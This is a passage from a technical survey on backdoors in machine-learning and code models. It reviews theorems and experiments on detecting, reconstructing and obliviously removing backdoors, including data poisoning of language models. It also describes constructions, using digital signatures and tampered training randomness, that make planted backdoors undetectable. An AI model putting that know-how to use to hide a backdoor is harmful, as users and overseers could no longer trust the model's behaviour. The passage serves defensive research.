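*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) comes closest to establishing an equivalence for inputs at run time. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to mislead a model trained without poisoned data or other tampering.

Suppose a detector classifies an original input correctly and, for every alteration up to distance $\epsilon$, either rejects the altered version or classifies it correctly too. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never refuses an input and classifies correctly despite alterations up to $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier uses the detector's answer. Otherwise, the classifier searches within distance $\epsilon/2$ of the input for one that the detector accepts and uses the answer for that one.

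The search always succeeds, because the original input is within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, so the detector's answer for it must be correct. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code that can detect ten errors can correct five. A similar construction turns a robust classifier into a detector that covers twice the distance.

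Detection is therefore easier by a factor of two in distance, and possibly in computing time, since the search may be too slow to be practical. Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against alterations for which the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later researchers broke many of them.

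The theorem doesn't carry over directly to backdoors. A backdoor detector has to recognize one attacker's trigger and may be wrong about other nearby inputs, so the search could settle on an input that the detector accepts but the model misclassifies. The theorem would apply to a detector that correctly handled *every* harmless edit to a function, with distance measured by the number of edits. Detection would then offer no large advantage against an attacker who can choose any such edit. It has an advantage against a planted trigger because the attacker has to commit to the trigger during training.

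### A flag that contains the correction

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse run-time detection of backdoors as a game. The attacker can replace the original model $f$ with any model $f^*$ from the same class, which gives it far more control than access to the data alone would.

1. The attacker chooses the distribution of inputs and the original model.
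2. Chance selects an input $x^*$ from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses $f^*$, which must differ from $f$ on $x^*$ but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and must work out which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\varepsilon\cdot \text{VC})\big),$$

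where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of models is: it is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Detection works reliably if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\text{VC}$.

The detector in the proof works out the correct answer for an input and compares it with the suspect model's answer. To do this, it labels random inputs with the suspect model, trains a new predictor on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ of them, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and applies the predictor to the input being checked. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, each predictor is trained on about 200,000 inputs, and the chance that these include an affected one is less than one in five. The detector repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most of the predictors disagree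 with the suspect model.

If this game has only two labels, detection and correction are the same problem, because a correct alarm means the original model's answer was the other label. For a model that writes code, an alarm wouldn't supply the right program, so correction could still be much harder than detection.

The guarantee is weak for large networks. If CodeBERT's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters, 125 million, the guarantee holds only for backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 125 million, and each predictor would need at least tens of millions of inputs. The theorem also assumes that the trigger is a random input, whereas someone who poisons data chooses a pattern. This makes the theorem's attacker weaker than a data poisoner, although it is stronger in another way, so the theorem doesn't directly cover poisoned data.

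The answer changes when computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of models that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence can even take less computation than learning, because the detector only has to check whether the input ends at an unusually deep leaf. A change that affects very few inputs must involve a long path through the tree. But for general circuits of moderate size, an attacker can use cryptography to hide the altered answer so well that no efficient detector does appreciably better than guessing.

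### What a dishonest trainer can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses two main constructions to show that inspecting a model can be futile if the attacker trained it.

The first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, to add a backdoor to any classifier. The model gives the attacker's chosen answer if small details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, contain a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help them make new ones, and the backdoor can be built to survive further training.

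In the second construction, the trainer runs a particular learning algorithm faithfully on unaltered data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Even a defender who has the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell the result from a clean model, as long as a certain lattice problem is hard. Spectral signatures, for instance, would fail because no training example is poisoned.

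Neither construction uses data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can find it. This is weak reassurance for code, where spectral signatures often miss poisoned examples, but Kaneko gives a stronger argument in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026).

If the secret rule for recognizing triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data, a model that acquires the backdoor has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can learn it too by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

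Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the attacker's key was a single secret position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded more often as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when recovering the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem is about reconstructing the rule and doesn't address whether a defender can detect that a backdoor exists or remove it. It also assumes the defender already has labelled triggered inputs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, about 47 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor several repair models, so a similar number of such inputs might be enough to learn the rule, but a defender who has never seen an attack would find them hard to obtain.

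### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

If some backdoors are undetectable, prevention may be the only option. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares prevention to washing hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. In the paper's threat model, the attacker may supply any model that is accurate on average and choose the input to attack.

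The approach starts from an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out $u$. Since each input is random, the errors vary from one attempt to the next, and the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right.

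Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input and queries the model at both. If the predictions are 3 at a distance of one unit and 5 at a distance of two, the answer at the input itself should be 1. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates. Each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input, so the attacker can't corrupt the predictions at many of them without spoiling the model's average accuracy.

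The basic method needs no labelled data. The number of queries it makes doesn't depend on the number of features, but small prediction errors grow in proportion to the number of features. Other versions cover polynomials and some simple yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

These results also apply to backdoors from poisoned data, because they don't depend on how the model was backdoored. But they rely on a strong assumption about the task, that the defender can work out the answer for one input from the answers for random others. There is no obvious way to do that for code. Whether a C function is vulnerable can depend on whether it uses `<` or `<=` in a single place, and the defender can't tell which from the labels of other functions.
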